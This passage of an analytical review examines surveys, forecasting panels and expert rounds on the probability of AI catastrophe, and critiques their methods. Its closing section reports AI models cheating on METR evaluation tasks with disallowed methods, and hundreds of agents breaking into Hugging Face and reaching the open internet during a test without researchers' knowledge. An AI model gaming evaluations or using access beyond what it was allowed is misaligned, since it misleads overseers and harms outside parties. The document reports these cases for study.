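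The median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, and the mean was 7%. The median was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 ESPAI waves. Zhang and colleagues attribute the medians for all five outcomes to "the median respondent", but these can't be one person's answers because they add up to only 75% (20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2%, from best to worst).

The figure may be lower because most of the 2019 respondents read about an easier milestone, machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. HLMI in the ESPAI has to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Machines that only meet the easier standard would be less powerful, so respondents could reasonably think them less dangerous.

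The people recontacted from 2016 got the old definition, which allows a rough check. Zhang and colleagues gave each respondent a score. If *p*₁ to *p*₅ are her probabilities for the five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, then

score = 2*p*₁ + *p*₂ − *p*₄ − 2*p*₅

The two groups' scores did not differ significantly, but a comparison of scores could easily miss the difference between a 5% and a 2% chance of disaster. A respondent who moves three percentage points from "extremely bad" to "more or less neutral" raises her score by only 0.06 on a scale from −2 to 2.

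The 2% is weak evidence that researchers were much less worried in 2019, since the mean of 7% isn't far from the 9% in the 2023 ESPAI. In the 2019 survey, 11% of respondents gave good outcomes a 100% probability.

### People who work on long-term AI safety

People whose job is to study the risk have given much higher estimates. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), polled people working on long-term AI topics at six organisations, including MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind. He asked how likely the overall value of the future was to be "drastically less than it could have been" for each of two reasons. The median of the 44 answers was 20% for too little technical safety research and 30% (mean 40%) for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

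The outcome in these questions is broader than extinction or disempowerment, because it includes a future in which people live well and keep control but achieve only a small part of what they could have. Respondents had also selected themselves twice, by choosing this work and then by answering. People who think the danger is negligible rarely choose to work on it, so a high figure from this group is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

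Even within this small community, estimates varied by employer. Five of the 27 people who named their employer worked at MIRI, and their median on the question about unintended behaviour was 70%. The median among those who named another employer was 26%, so the MIRI respondents alone do not explain the high result.

A second survey in 2021 received 75 answers from an overlapping set of organisations and found a median probability of 10% and a mean of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. The question also covered deliberate misuse, so the figures should have been higher than Bensinger's, but they were lower. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI. The answer formats also differed. Bensinger let people type any number, while the other survey offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look normal.

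### Is a catastrophe plausible?

Many researchers have no exact probability in mind. An agree-or-disagree question spares them from inventing one, but readers then have to guess how likely a claim must seem to respondents before they agree with it.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022. Of those who took a side, 36% agreed it is "plausible" that "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems" could cause a disaster this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". The scale had no neutral option, and respondents were told to choose "weakly agree" or "weakly disagree" if they leaned even slightly either way.

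One person might call an event plausible if it has a 1% chance of happening, and another only if it has a 20% chance. In the ESPAI of the same summer, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If "plausible" meant 10% or more to the NLP researchers, they were somewhat less worried than the ESPAI respondents, and if it meant 1% or more, they were much less worried.

The surveys also ask about different events. Humanity could survive a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war, so such a catastrophe should be more likely than extinction. But the phrase "decisions made by AI" seems to exclude cases such as a terrorist using a chatbot to design a virus. These differences push the answers in opposite directions by unknown amounts.

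The statement drew many complaints. Some respondents said they would have agreed if the comparison had been milder than all-out nuclear war, and Michael and colleagues conclude that 36% underestimates how many are seriously concerned about negative impacts. That is fair for harm in general, but it gives no reason to raise the figure for catastrophes as bad as nuclear war, since these respondents rejected the statement because of that comparison. Others objected that AI systems don't make decisions at all, because every output results from human choices about data, design and use. Someone with this view might disagree with the statement and still expect a disaster.

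Here too, some respondents were both hopeful and worried. Most (87%) expected NLP research to have a positive effect on the world, and 23% agreed with both that and the statement about catastrophe. Women (46%) and people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority (53%) were more likely than others to call a catastrophe plausible. Michael and colleagues suggest this is because these groups have more experience of technology harming them. In the 2023 ESPAI, by contrast, women tended to expect less extreme outcomes.

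The sample has clear weaknesses. The team advertised the survey through mailing lists, social media and a conference, and 37% of respondents heard about it on Twitter. The results cover 327 people with at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of those who qualified. Of these 327 people, 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's professional association. Another 8% were in Asia and the Pacific, compared with 26% of the association's members.

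### How well researchers know each other's views

Michael and colleagues also tested whether NLP researchers knew what their peers thought. At the end of each survey section, respondents guessed what share of the target group would agree with each statement, choosing one of five ranges (0 to 20%, 20 to 40% and so on). The team counted each guess as the midpoint of its range and compared the average guess with the actual result.

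| Statement | Actual agreement | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Larger versions of existing methods will solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| NLP researchers should draw more on neighbouring fields | 82% | 53% |
| NLP focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% | 58% |
| A text-only model could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |

Respondents estimated their colleagues' views accurately on some controversies and very inaccurately on others. They underestimated, by more than 15 points, how many of their colleagues thought NLP research was good for the world. Michael and colleagues suggest that pessimists may get more than their share of public attention. They also mention that the errors could arise because people who don't know the answer tend to guess near 50%, which pulls the average towards the middle. All the large errors in the table are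 in that direction, so the test can't distinguish a distorted public debate from ignorance.

More confident respondents did not guess their colleagues' views more accurately. Those who felt "completely confident" in their guesses were off by 20.9 points on average, while those who were "slightly confident" were off by 18.5. Even a researcher with years of experience may therefore be wrong about what "everyone in the field" thinks about extinction, which is a good reason to do surveys. However, the test only measures how well researchers know their colleagues' opinions, and those opinions about the future could still be wrong.

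### Concerned, but finding the risk overstated

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) used statements of this kind to look for the beliefs behind the disagreement. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and 111 replied. His survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated nine statements on a five-point scale with a neutral middle. The table shows six of the statements.

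| Statement | Agreed or strongly agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AI systems will be tools without goals or drives of their own | 37% |
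| People can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly | 35% |

A newspaper could accurately report either that 77% of respondents want their colleagues to worry about catastrophe or that 43% think the danger is exaggerated. At least 20% (77% + 43% − 100%) must have agreed with both statements. A researcher could consistently hold both views by thinking, for example, that the risk is 2%, that campaigners talk as if it were 50%, and that 2% is still enough to justify concern.

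Field's respondents seem more concerned about self-preservation than ESPAI respondents were about power-seeking in 2043, which had a median answer below even odds. Field set no date, though, and "sufficiently advanced" lets respondents imagine a system as capable as it would have to be for the statement to be true. Someone who expects such drives not to appear until 2080 would agree with Field's statement and could still give the ESPAI trait a low probability.

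Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw future AI as a tool also tended to think it could be switched off and that the risks were overstated. People who expected AI systems to develop their own drives tended to think researchers should worry. He also asked how well respondents knew technical terms, and those who knew the AI safety terms were less likely to hold the "tool" views.

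One of these terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying in operation. Only 21% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The abstract says that only 21% "had heard of" it, which doesn't match the detailed results. Field infers that some scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it.

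That may be true of some people, but his data don't establish it. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Worry may also have led people to read about the risks, as it may have for the ESPAI respondents who had thought most about AI risk. And people can know the idea without knowing the term, since half the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge although most barely knew the name for the argument.

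Field's most striking comparison is based on very few people. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15%, or about four people out of 26, thought AI could always be turned off, compared with 41% of the rest. The average scores that Field reports for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, so that group seems to have had seven members, and none of them can have agreed that AI can always be turned off. If all seven knew the term, excluding them would raise the 15% to about 21%. The gap would still be large, but the 21% would be based on about 19 people.

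He also ran an experiment that comes closer to testing his explanation. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned texts, including a passage by Stuart Russell on the alignment problem and, as a control, a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. If ignorance of the arguments were the main cause of scepticism, reading one might have had more effect. But the result doesn't settle the matter, because only 87 people got past this stage, roughly 22 for each text, and a few minutes' reading is a weak substitute for knowing a field.

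### What worries researchers most

A team at University College London asked researchers in more than 90 countries an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" Ananya Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that over 4,000 people took part. Karanam did most of the sorting of 3,718 answers into topics by hand, and existential risk came sixteenth among those topics.

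| Topic | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Manipulation | 1.9% |
| No worries at all | 1.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Karanam calls this "a clear corrective to the media hype surrounding existential risk". On her reading, researchers mostly regard AI as a normal technology and worry about who uses it and how. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. She adds that the share naming existential risk was about the same in universities and in industry, and that looking only at this share misses a larger group who worried about controlling advanced AI or aligning it with human values.

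The 3.4% is compatible with a median extinction estimate of 5% or 10%, because the two figures come from different questions. A hundred researchers could all put the risk of extinction at 5% and still all name fake news as their main worry, because they expect AI to flood the internet with it. The share of people who name a risk first can't be converted into a probability, or into the share who take the risk seriously.

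Many researchers may worry about a risk that few mentioned in the London team's survey. Only 1.9% of the answers mentioned manipulation, but 79% of the researchers asked in the 2023 ESPAI thought that the manipulation of public opinion deserved substantial or extreme concern. The ESPAI asked researchers to rate this scenario, while the London team recorded only what came to mind.

A reader who takes extinction seriously could also object that the table splits up related worries. It lists alignment and control, existential risk, and disempowerment as separate topics, although a worry about losing control of AI could belong to any of them. Together they make up as much as 8.4% of the answers, close to the figure for misinformation. But the topics about how people use AI would form a much larger group if they were combined too.

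The percentages for all 50 topics add up to about 137%, so an answer could count towards more than one topic. The 3.4% therefore seems to be the share of answers that mentioned existential risk at all, perhaps alongside other concerns. This strengthens Karanam's case a little, since people can mention a worry without ranking it first.

The survey is good evidence about AI researchers' priorities. Unprompted, few of them mention human extinction, and far more mention what people do with AI. The ESPAI's ranking of concerns shows a similar pattern. The typical AI researcher is not preoccupied with extinction. But a risk that few people name first may still deserve a great deal of work, and the open question did not measure how much work researchers think it deserves.

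### Interviews about AI that automates AI research

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about automating AI research, including the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), they report that 20 of the 25 identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

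The 80% figure is weak evidence about researchers in general. The team invited 182 people, many of them because they had written about self-improving AI, had papers at workshops on related subjects, or knew someone who had already taken part. The interviewers spent much of each conversation on automated research before asking how worried the person was about its risks "compared to other AI risks". A researcher who would have answered "misinformation" to the London team's open question could easily have been among the 20.

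In 18 interviews, the researcher said automated research would make other dangers worse. As one put it, "It just speeds up other threat models." In 17, the researcher feared that AI would develop faster than people could learn to understand or control it. Six mentioned the concentration of power in whoever automated research first, and six mentioned the loss of jobs or of any role for human researchers. The main fear was therefore about speed, and a person can have that fear without a view on whether AI systems will seek power.

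Sixteen of the researchers interviewed gave technical reasons to doubt that progress would be explosive, such as shortages of computing power or the difficulty of telling good research ideas from bad ones. At least 11 of them must therefore also have ranked the risk among the worst.

The group included seven researchers at frontier companies and four who had left them. The ESPAI probably under-represents such people. Field and colleagues found that most of the current company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, whereas academics more often expected major obstacles. Everyone at a frontier company said that colleagues regularly discussed the subject. Some academics said that raising it could damage a person's reputation.

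Participants offered several explanations for this divide over how fast AI will advance. They said that company staff see the newest systems and have watched earlier objections fail, that people who expect fast progress are more likely to leave a university for such a company, and that the companies have investors to impress. The first explanation could be a reason to trust company staff's judgement more, and the other two could be reasons to trust it less. Someone can expect very fast progress and still think that people will keep control, so the interviews don't show whether frontier researchers would give higher or lower extinction estimates than the ESPAI's respondents.

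Field and colleagues did not choose participants at random, and they do not claim to show a consensus among AI researchers. One of them developed the themes alone, and the language model Claude sorted the transcripts into the categories used in the charts, including the one on how serious the risk is. The team did not measure how far a second human reader would have agreed. With only 25 people, a few borderline cases could change the results noticeably. If three of the 20 had been classified differently, the share would fall from 80% to 68%.

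### Question types and results

| Type of question | Study | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an extremely bad outcome from human-level or high-level AI | Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 373 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML | Median 2%, mean 7% |
| Probability that the future is drastically worse because AI does not do what its users intend | Bensinger, 2021 | 44 people working on long-term AI topics | Median 30%, mean 40% |
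| Agree or disagree: a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war is plausible this century | Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 327 NLP researchers | 36% agreed |
| Agree or disagree: researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Field, published 2025 | 111 AI experts | 77% agreed |
| Agree or disagree: catastrophic risks are generally overstated | Field, published 2025 | The same 111 | 43% agreed |
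| Open question: what worries you most about AI? | Karanam | 3,718 answers from researchers in over 90 countries | 3.4% mentioned existential risk |
| Interview about automating AI research | Field and colleagues, 2025 | 25 researchers at companies, universities and nonprofits | 20 of 25 put it among the most severe and urgent risks |

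## Forecasting panels and expert rounds with feedback

Researchers answer the ESPAI alone, in about 15 minutes, for a flat $50. They don't have to justify their estimates, and they don't see anyone else's. Other projects give participants more time, ask for their reasons, let them read opposing arguments and revise their answers, and in some cases pay them for accuracy.

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. The panel includes experts, members of the public and 60 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of five or six questions, each with background data and exact rules for deciding the right answer. Members explain every forecast in writing. Experts earn $2,000 a year, and the institute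 awards prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and superforecasters spent 90 minutes.

Asking for this much work makes recruitment harder. Only 280 of the 4,013 experts on the institute's lists (7%) completed a survey, about half the ESPAI's response rate in 2023. People with ties to effective altruism made up 28% of the respondents but 14% of those invited. The institute gave their answers less weight to correct for this, and the results barely changed. But weighting can't correct for differences of opinion that the institute couldn't observe.

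A panel can follow the same people over time. In spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters again rated AI's likely impact by 2040, on a scale of technological importance that goes up to 10. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 74% stayed within one point of their answer from nine months earlier, and the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. A change in who answered can't explain that rise, but it could explain the rise in the ESPAI's extinction estimates between 2023 and 2024.

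### Scoring a question that nobody can check

Forecasters can earn accuracy prizes only if someone can score their answers. A common method is a squared penalty. Someone who gives an event the probability *p* loses (1 − *p*)² if it happens and *p*² if it doesn't. If she really believes the probability is *q*, she expects to lose

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. She therefore does best by stating what she believes. But the method needs an outcome. Nobody can pay out in 2026 on a forecast for 2100, and human extinction would leave nobody to collect.

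One way round this is reciprocal scoring, in which people predict what other skilled forecasters will say and are penalised more the further off they are. If everyone has the same evidence and thinks carefully, a good guess at the group's answer should also be a good guess at the truth. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* describes a related method for identifying talented forecasters before any outcomes are known, based on how closely their answers resemble those of their peers.

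Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other's answers encourages agreement whether or not the group is right. If everyone has read that experts put the risk at 5%, predicting 5% will win the prize even if the true risk is 0.1% or 50%. A forecaster who has noticed something the others missed earns more by ignoring it. Organisers therefore need to ask forecasters both what they believe and what they expect others to say, and keep the two sets of answers separate.

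For LEAP's first report, panel members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. They then predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. Murphy and colleagues originally misreported this predicted share of the panel as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario.

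Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to say so, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose it anyway. The average share she expects is

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

and under a squared penalty 26% is her best answer, although her probability is 20%. If the penalty were simply the distance from the true share, her best answer would be 10%. Nor can a reader work backwards from the answer. A panellist who says 50% may think rapid progress is a coin toss that everyone will recognise, or may be certain that progress will be ambiguous and the panel will split.

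After readers pointed out the mistake, the institute changed the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording matches the question, but it doesn't correct any answers based on a misreading. One superforecaster on the panel said he had thought the question asked how likely the scenario was, and nobody knows how many others did the same.

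A LEAP question from 2026 avoids most of this problem. Experts estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists, and the median answer was 80%. This is a real probability because the panel either will or won't reach a majority, but it measures how likely the panel is to agree rather than how likely the technology is to exist.

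### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people in 2022. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were mostly specialists in particular threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Over four months they made forecasts, explained them, debated them in writing and revised them. The organisers rewarded persuasion as well as forecasting, and used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions. The table gives the median forecasts of about 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters.

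| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

"Extinction" meant a world population below 5,000. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that this would be hard to bring about, since people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive the blasts of a nuclear war. It suggests that participants may have rated AI the most likely cause of extinction because an AI could hunt down survivors. The definition excludes futures in which AI systems permanently rule billions of living people, but the ESPAI's general extinction question would count them. The experts' 3% is therefore not evidence that they were less worried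 than the ESPAI respondents, whose median was 5%.

In the tournament described in *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023), the AI experts' estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters'. The report describes "minimal convergence" even after participants had exchanged millions of words in debate.

In theory, the participants' forecasts should have converged. If a well-informed person who has seen the same evidence puts a risk eight times higher than you do, each of you has reason to move toward the other's estimate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants instead looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more when no outcome could later embarrass them. They also report that the strongest believers in AI risk made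 especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

The pattern in the forecasts could also arise without confirmation-seeking. Someone who expects dangerous systems in the 2040s should give ordinary answers about the next few years and alarming ones about 2100. The misjudgement of other people's views is harder to explain this way, but a person can misjudge her colleagues' views and still be right about AI. The superforecasters didn't change their forecasts either, so confirmation-seeking would have to explain that as well.

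The tournament's estimates were also not independent of earlier surveys. The background material on AI risk listed seven previous forecasts, four of which were 5%. A critic suggested that the experts had been reluctant to move far from that number. The superforecasters ended up far below it, so either they were better at resisting the list's influence or that influence was weak.

### Looking for the source of the disagreement

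The institute then held a smaller, more intensive debate. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI. The "concerned" group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The "skeptical" group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The institute chose participants for their disagreement, so neither figure represents experts or superforecasters in general.

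Part of the gap came from the definition of existential catastrophe, which covered only extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover. A violent takeover that killed hundreds of millions and left the survivors under AI rule might not qualify. When the organisers asked instead about more than 60% of humanity dying within five years, the concerned group's median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%. That reduced the ratio between the two groups' estimates from 167 to 32. The skeptics evidently thought a disaster was much more likely to kill most people than to cause extinction or permanent collapse.

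The participants also searched for "cruxes", questions that will be settled by 2030 and whose answers should change people's forecasts for 2100. One was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The numbers in this table are invented, but they average out to the two groups' real estimates.

| | Chance that evaluators find these abilities | Risk by 2100 if they do | Risk by 2100 if they don't |
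|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant | 40% | 26% | 16% |
| Skeptic | 10% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

If evaluators found no such abilities, the gap between these two people would shrink from about 20 percentage points to 16. If they found them, the gap would grow to nearly 26, because the concerned participant would become more worried and the skeptic, whose view the finding would contradict, would hardly react.

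The real cruxes did little better. The institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, reports that one of the best would be expected to close about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Neither group changed its views much during the project. They were far closer on whether AI would do severe harm within a thousand years by causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The skeptics thus saw a real risk of severe harm in the long run, but they mostly rejected the idea that AI would end humanity this century, and nothing they expected to see by 2030 was likely to change their minds.

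### A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity

LEAP covered this subject in May and June 2026, defining a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people today) within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI directly causes such a catastrophe, for different rates of AI progress up to 2030.

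| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave a figure of 12% for 2100 without assuming any particular speed of progress. LEAP's experts gave a lower figure even when they assumed rapid progress. LEAP has a wider group of experts, including economists and policy researchers, and the tournament median came from about 30 people.

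Both rows of the table are conditional forecasts. Combining them into one overall estimate would require a forecast for moderate progress and a probability for each of the three scenarios. The 23% for rapid progress in LEAP's first report can't be used as that scenario's probability because it was a predicted share of votes.

The panellists' written reasons partly address Tim van Erven's complaint that the ESPAI asks about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

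Most of the panel expects such a smaller disaster. The institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62%, and the median member of the public 35%. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts here, so their low extinction estimates in the tournament can't simply reflect general optimism about AI.

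### The MIT rounds

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues at MIT and other institutions used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds. After each round, they see how the group answered and why, and can revise their answers. Anonymity keeps people from deferring to a famous colleague, and reading the reasons exposes disagreements that come only from misunderstanding the question. The study began with 272 experts from 37 countries in September 2025, and 214 of them completed the third round that November.

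The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI-designed weapons, and rated only those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", covered harms such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy.

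If organisations carried on as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030. AI systems with dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate, 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" countermeasures, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. The estimate for misaligned AI, the category closest to the ESPAI's questions about goals, fell from about 17% to 9%.

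The trade publication IDM (2026) reported these results alongside a 3% chance of human extinction this century, which was the AI experts' median in the 2022 tournament. It left out the superforecasters' 0.38%. The two studies asked about very different events, but a reader could easily conclude from the figures that experts had become several times more worried.

A million deaths is about one person in 8,000. The threshold in the LEAP question is 800 times higher, and extinction in the tournament meant the death of nearly everyone. Financial losses alone can meet the MIT threshold. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005. If losses over the five years count together, just over $20 billion a year would be enough, and the FBI put cybercrime losses for 2025 at nearly $21 billion. An expert could, without contradiction, give a 20% chance to a catastrophe of this kind by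 2030 and a 0.01% chance to extinction.

Saeri and colleagues make the same point about the tournament's figures for 2030, which run from 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. They also warn against combining their own 24 figures, because the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the risks were independent, eighteen of them at 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸).

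The MIT estimates look high even compared with LEAP's answers to a question with a similar financial threshold. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance to an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Together, these imply about a 16% chance by 2031, from all AI causes. The MIT experts gave a higher probability to harm from dangerous capabilities alone by 2030, even though their threshold for deaths was far higher. Some of the difference may come from MIT counting damage to democracy and privacy, and some from its use of means rather than medians. Recruitment probably matters too, because some MIT participants nominated themselves and all rated the dangers they specialised in.

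### What forecasting skill adds

*Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, by Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, describes growing evidence that forecasting skill is a stable trait and that people with a record of high accuracy tend to stay accurate. That is a reason to take superforecasters' low extinction estimates seriously, especially since specialists in a danger often chose the subject because they already found it plausible.

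But they earned those records mostly on geopolitical questions that were settled fairly soon, and the usual scoring hardly tests whether someone can tell one small probability from another. Under the squared penalty, saying *p* when the true chance is *q* adds (*p* − *q*)² to a forecaster's expected penalty. Saying 60% when the truth is 50% adds 0.01. Saying 3% when the truth is 0.38%, which is the gap between the tournament's two groups, adds only 0.0007, so a forecaster could make that kind of mistake for years and still rank among the best. In the institute's own experiment on the public, changing the answer format moved the median by a factor of 750,000, which suggests that judgements of small risks can be very unsteady.

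Long time horizons are a further problem. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise can therefore improve forecasts over decades in some subjects, but nobody has a comparable record for AI. LEAP should eventually supply part of one, although by May 2026 the length of software task an AI system could complete was already within 20 minutes of the median expert forecast for the end of the year.

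Superforecasters typically start with how often similar things have happened and adjust from there. They can draw on many past wars and elections, but there are no past cases of machines more capable than people, so their answer depends heavily on which comparison they pick. New technologies have never wiped out humanity, which suggests a very low probability of extinction, while more capable species have driven many others extinct, which suggests a higher one. AI experts know more about how the systems work, but they have to make the same choice, and neither group can find out in time whether it chose well, even with prizes for accuracy.

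## How well researchers' expectations have matched events

Extinction forecasts can't be checked, but the researchers who gave them in 2023 also predicted how AI systems would behave by 2043 and when machines would be able to do particular tasks. Those predictions can be compared with the three years of events since. So far, the researchers seem to have been about right on behaviour, but to have expected much slower progress in mathematics than has occurred. It is too early to tell whether they were right about physical work.

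### Behaviour that developers did not intend

METR, a research organisation that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, reports a "time horizon" for each system, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the system completes half the time. In June 2026, METR could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks, passing them with methods that were not allowed (METR, 2026).

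| How METR counts the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (it discards those attempts) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

Suppose a system faces ten long tasks, completes three properly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if those five tasks are excluded. A few such decisions can change METR's result a lot, since only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR does not consider its result robust under any of the three counting methods.

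The second case did harm outside the laboratory. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the researchers' knowledge. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 700 AI agents did this to solve a problem. OpenAI and METR later described gaps in OpenAI's test procedures and how hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

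| Trait in the 2023 survey | Answer for 2043 | Bearing of the 2026 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Finds unexpected ways to achieve goals | 82.3% likely or very likely | Both cases fit |
| Frequently surprises humans | 69.1% likely or very likely | Both were surprising, but neither gives a frequency |
| Sometimes deceives humans without this being intended | Median "even chance" or higher | Cheating fits if the system passed the result off as genuine |
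| Takes actions to attain power | Median below "even chance" | The break-in fits only a broad reading |

None of this settles the trait questions, because they were about leading systems in 2043 and developers might train the behaviour away by then. But a respondent who doubted in 2023 that systems with this behaviour could exist within twenty years would now find that view hard to defend.

The last row matters most, because power-seeking was the trait that respondents least expected. Agents that take access to other people's computers have gained power in a weak sense, because that access is a resource. But they seem to have wanted it for one test, and Carlsmith's argument depends on systems gathering power widely enough to shut people out. Power-seeking therefore arrived 17 years early if the weak sense counts, but hasn't arrived yet if the stronger sense is required.

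### What an early sighting does to an extinction estimate

A piece of evidence should change a person's estimate only as far as it is likelier in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. In odds form,

new odds = old odds × *P*(evidence | catastrophe) / *P*(evidence | no catastrophe)

A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and expect AI to use unexpected methods in 95% of cases where extinction follows and 82% of cases where it doesn't. Seeing AI use such methods would multiply her odds by about 1.16, raising her estimate from 5% to 5.7%. The change is small because she thought the behaviour was likely either way.

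Seeing power-seeking would raise her estimate more. If she expected it in 80% of the bad worlds and 40% of the others, seeing it would double her odds and raise her estimate to 9.5%. These inputs are invented, and AI Impacts did not ask for anything like them. They show why learning whether the Hugging Face agents were seeking power would be more informative than another example of cheating.

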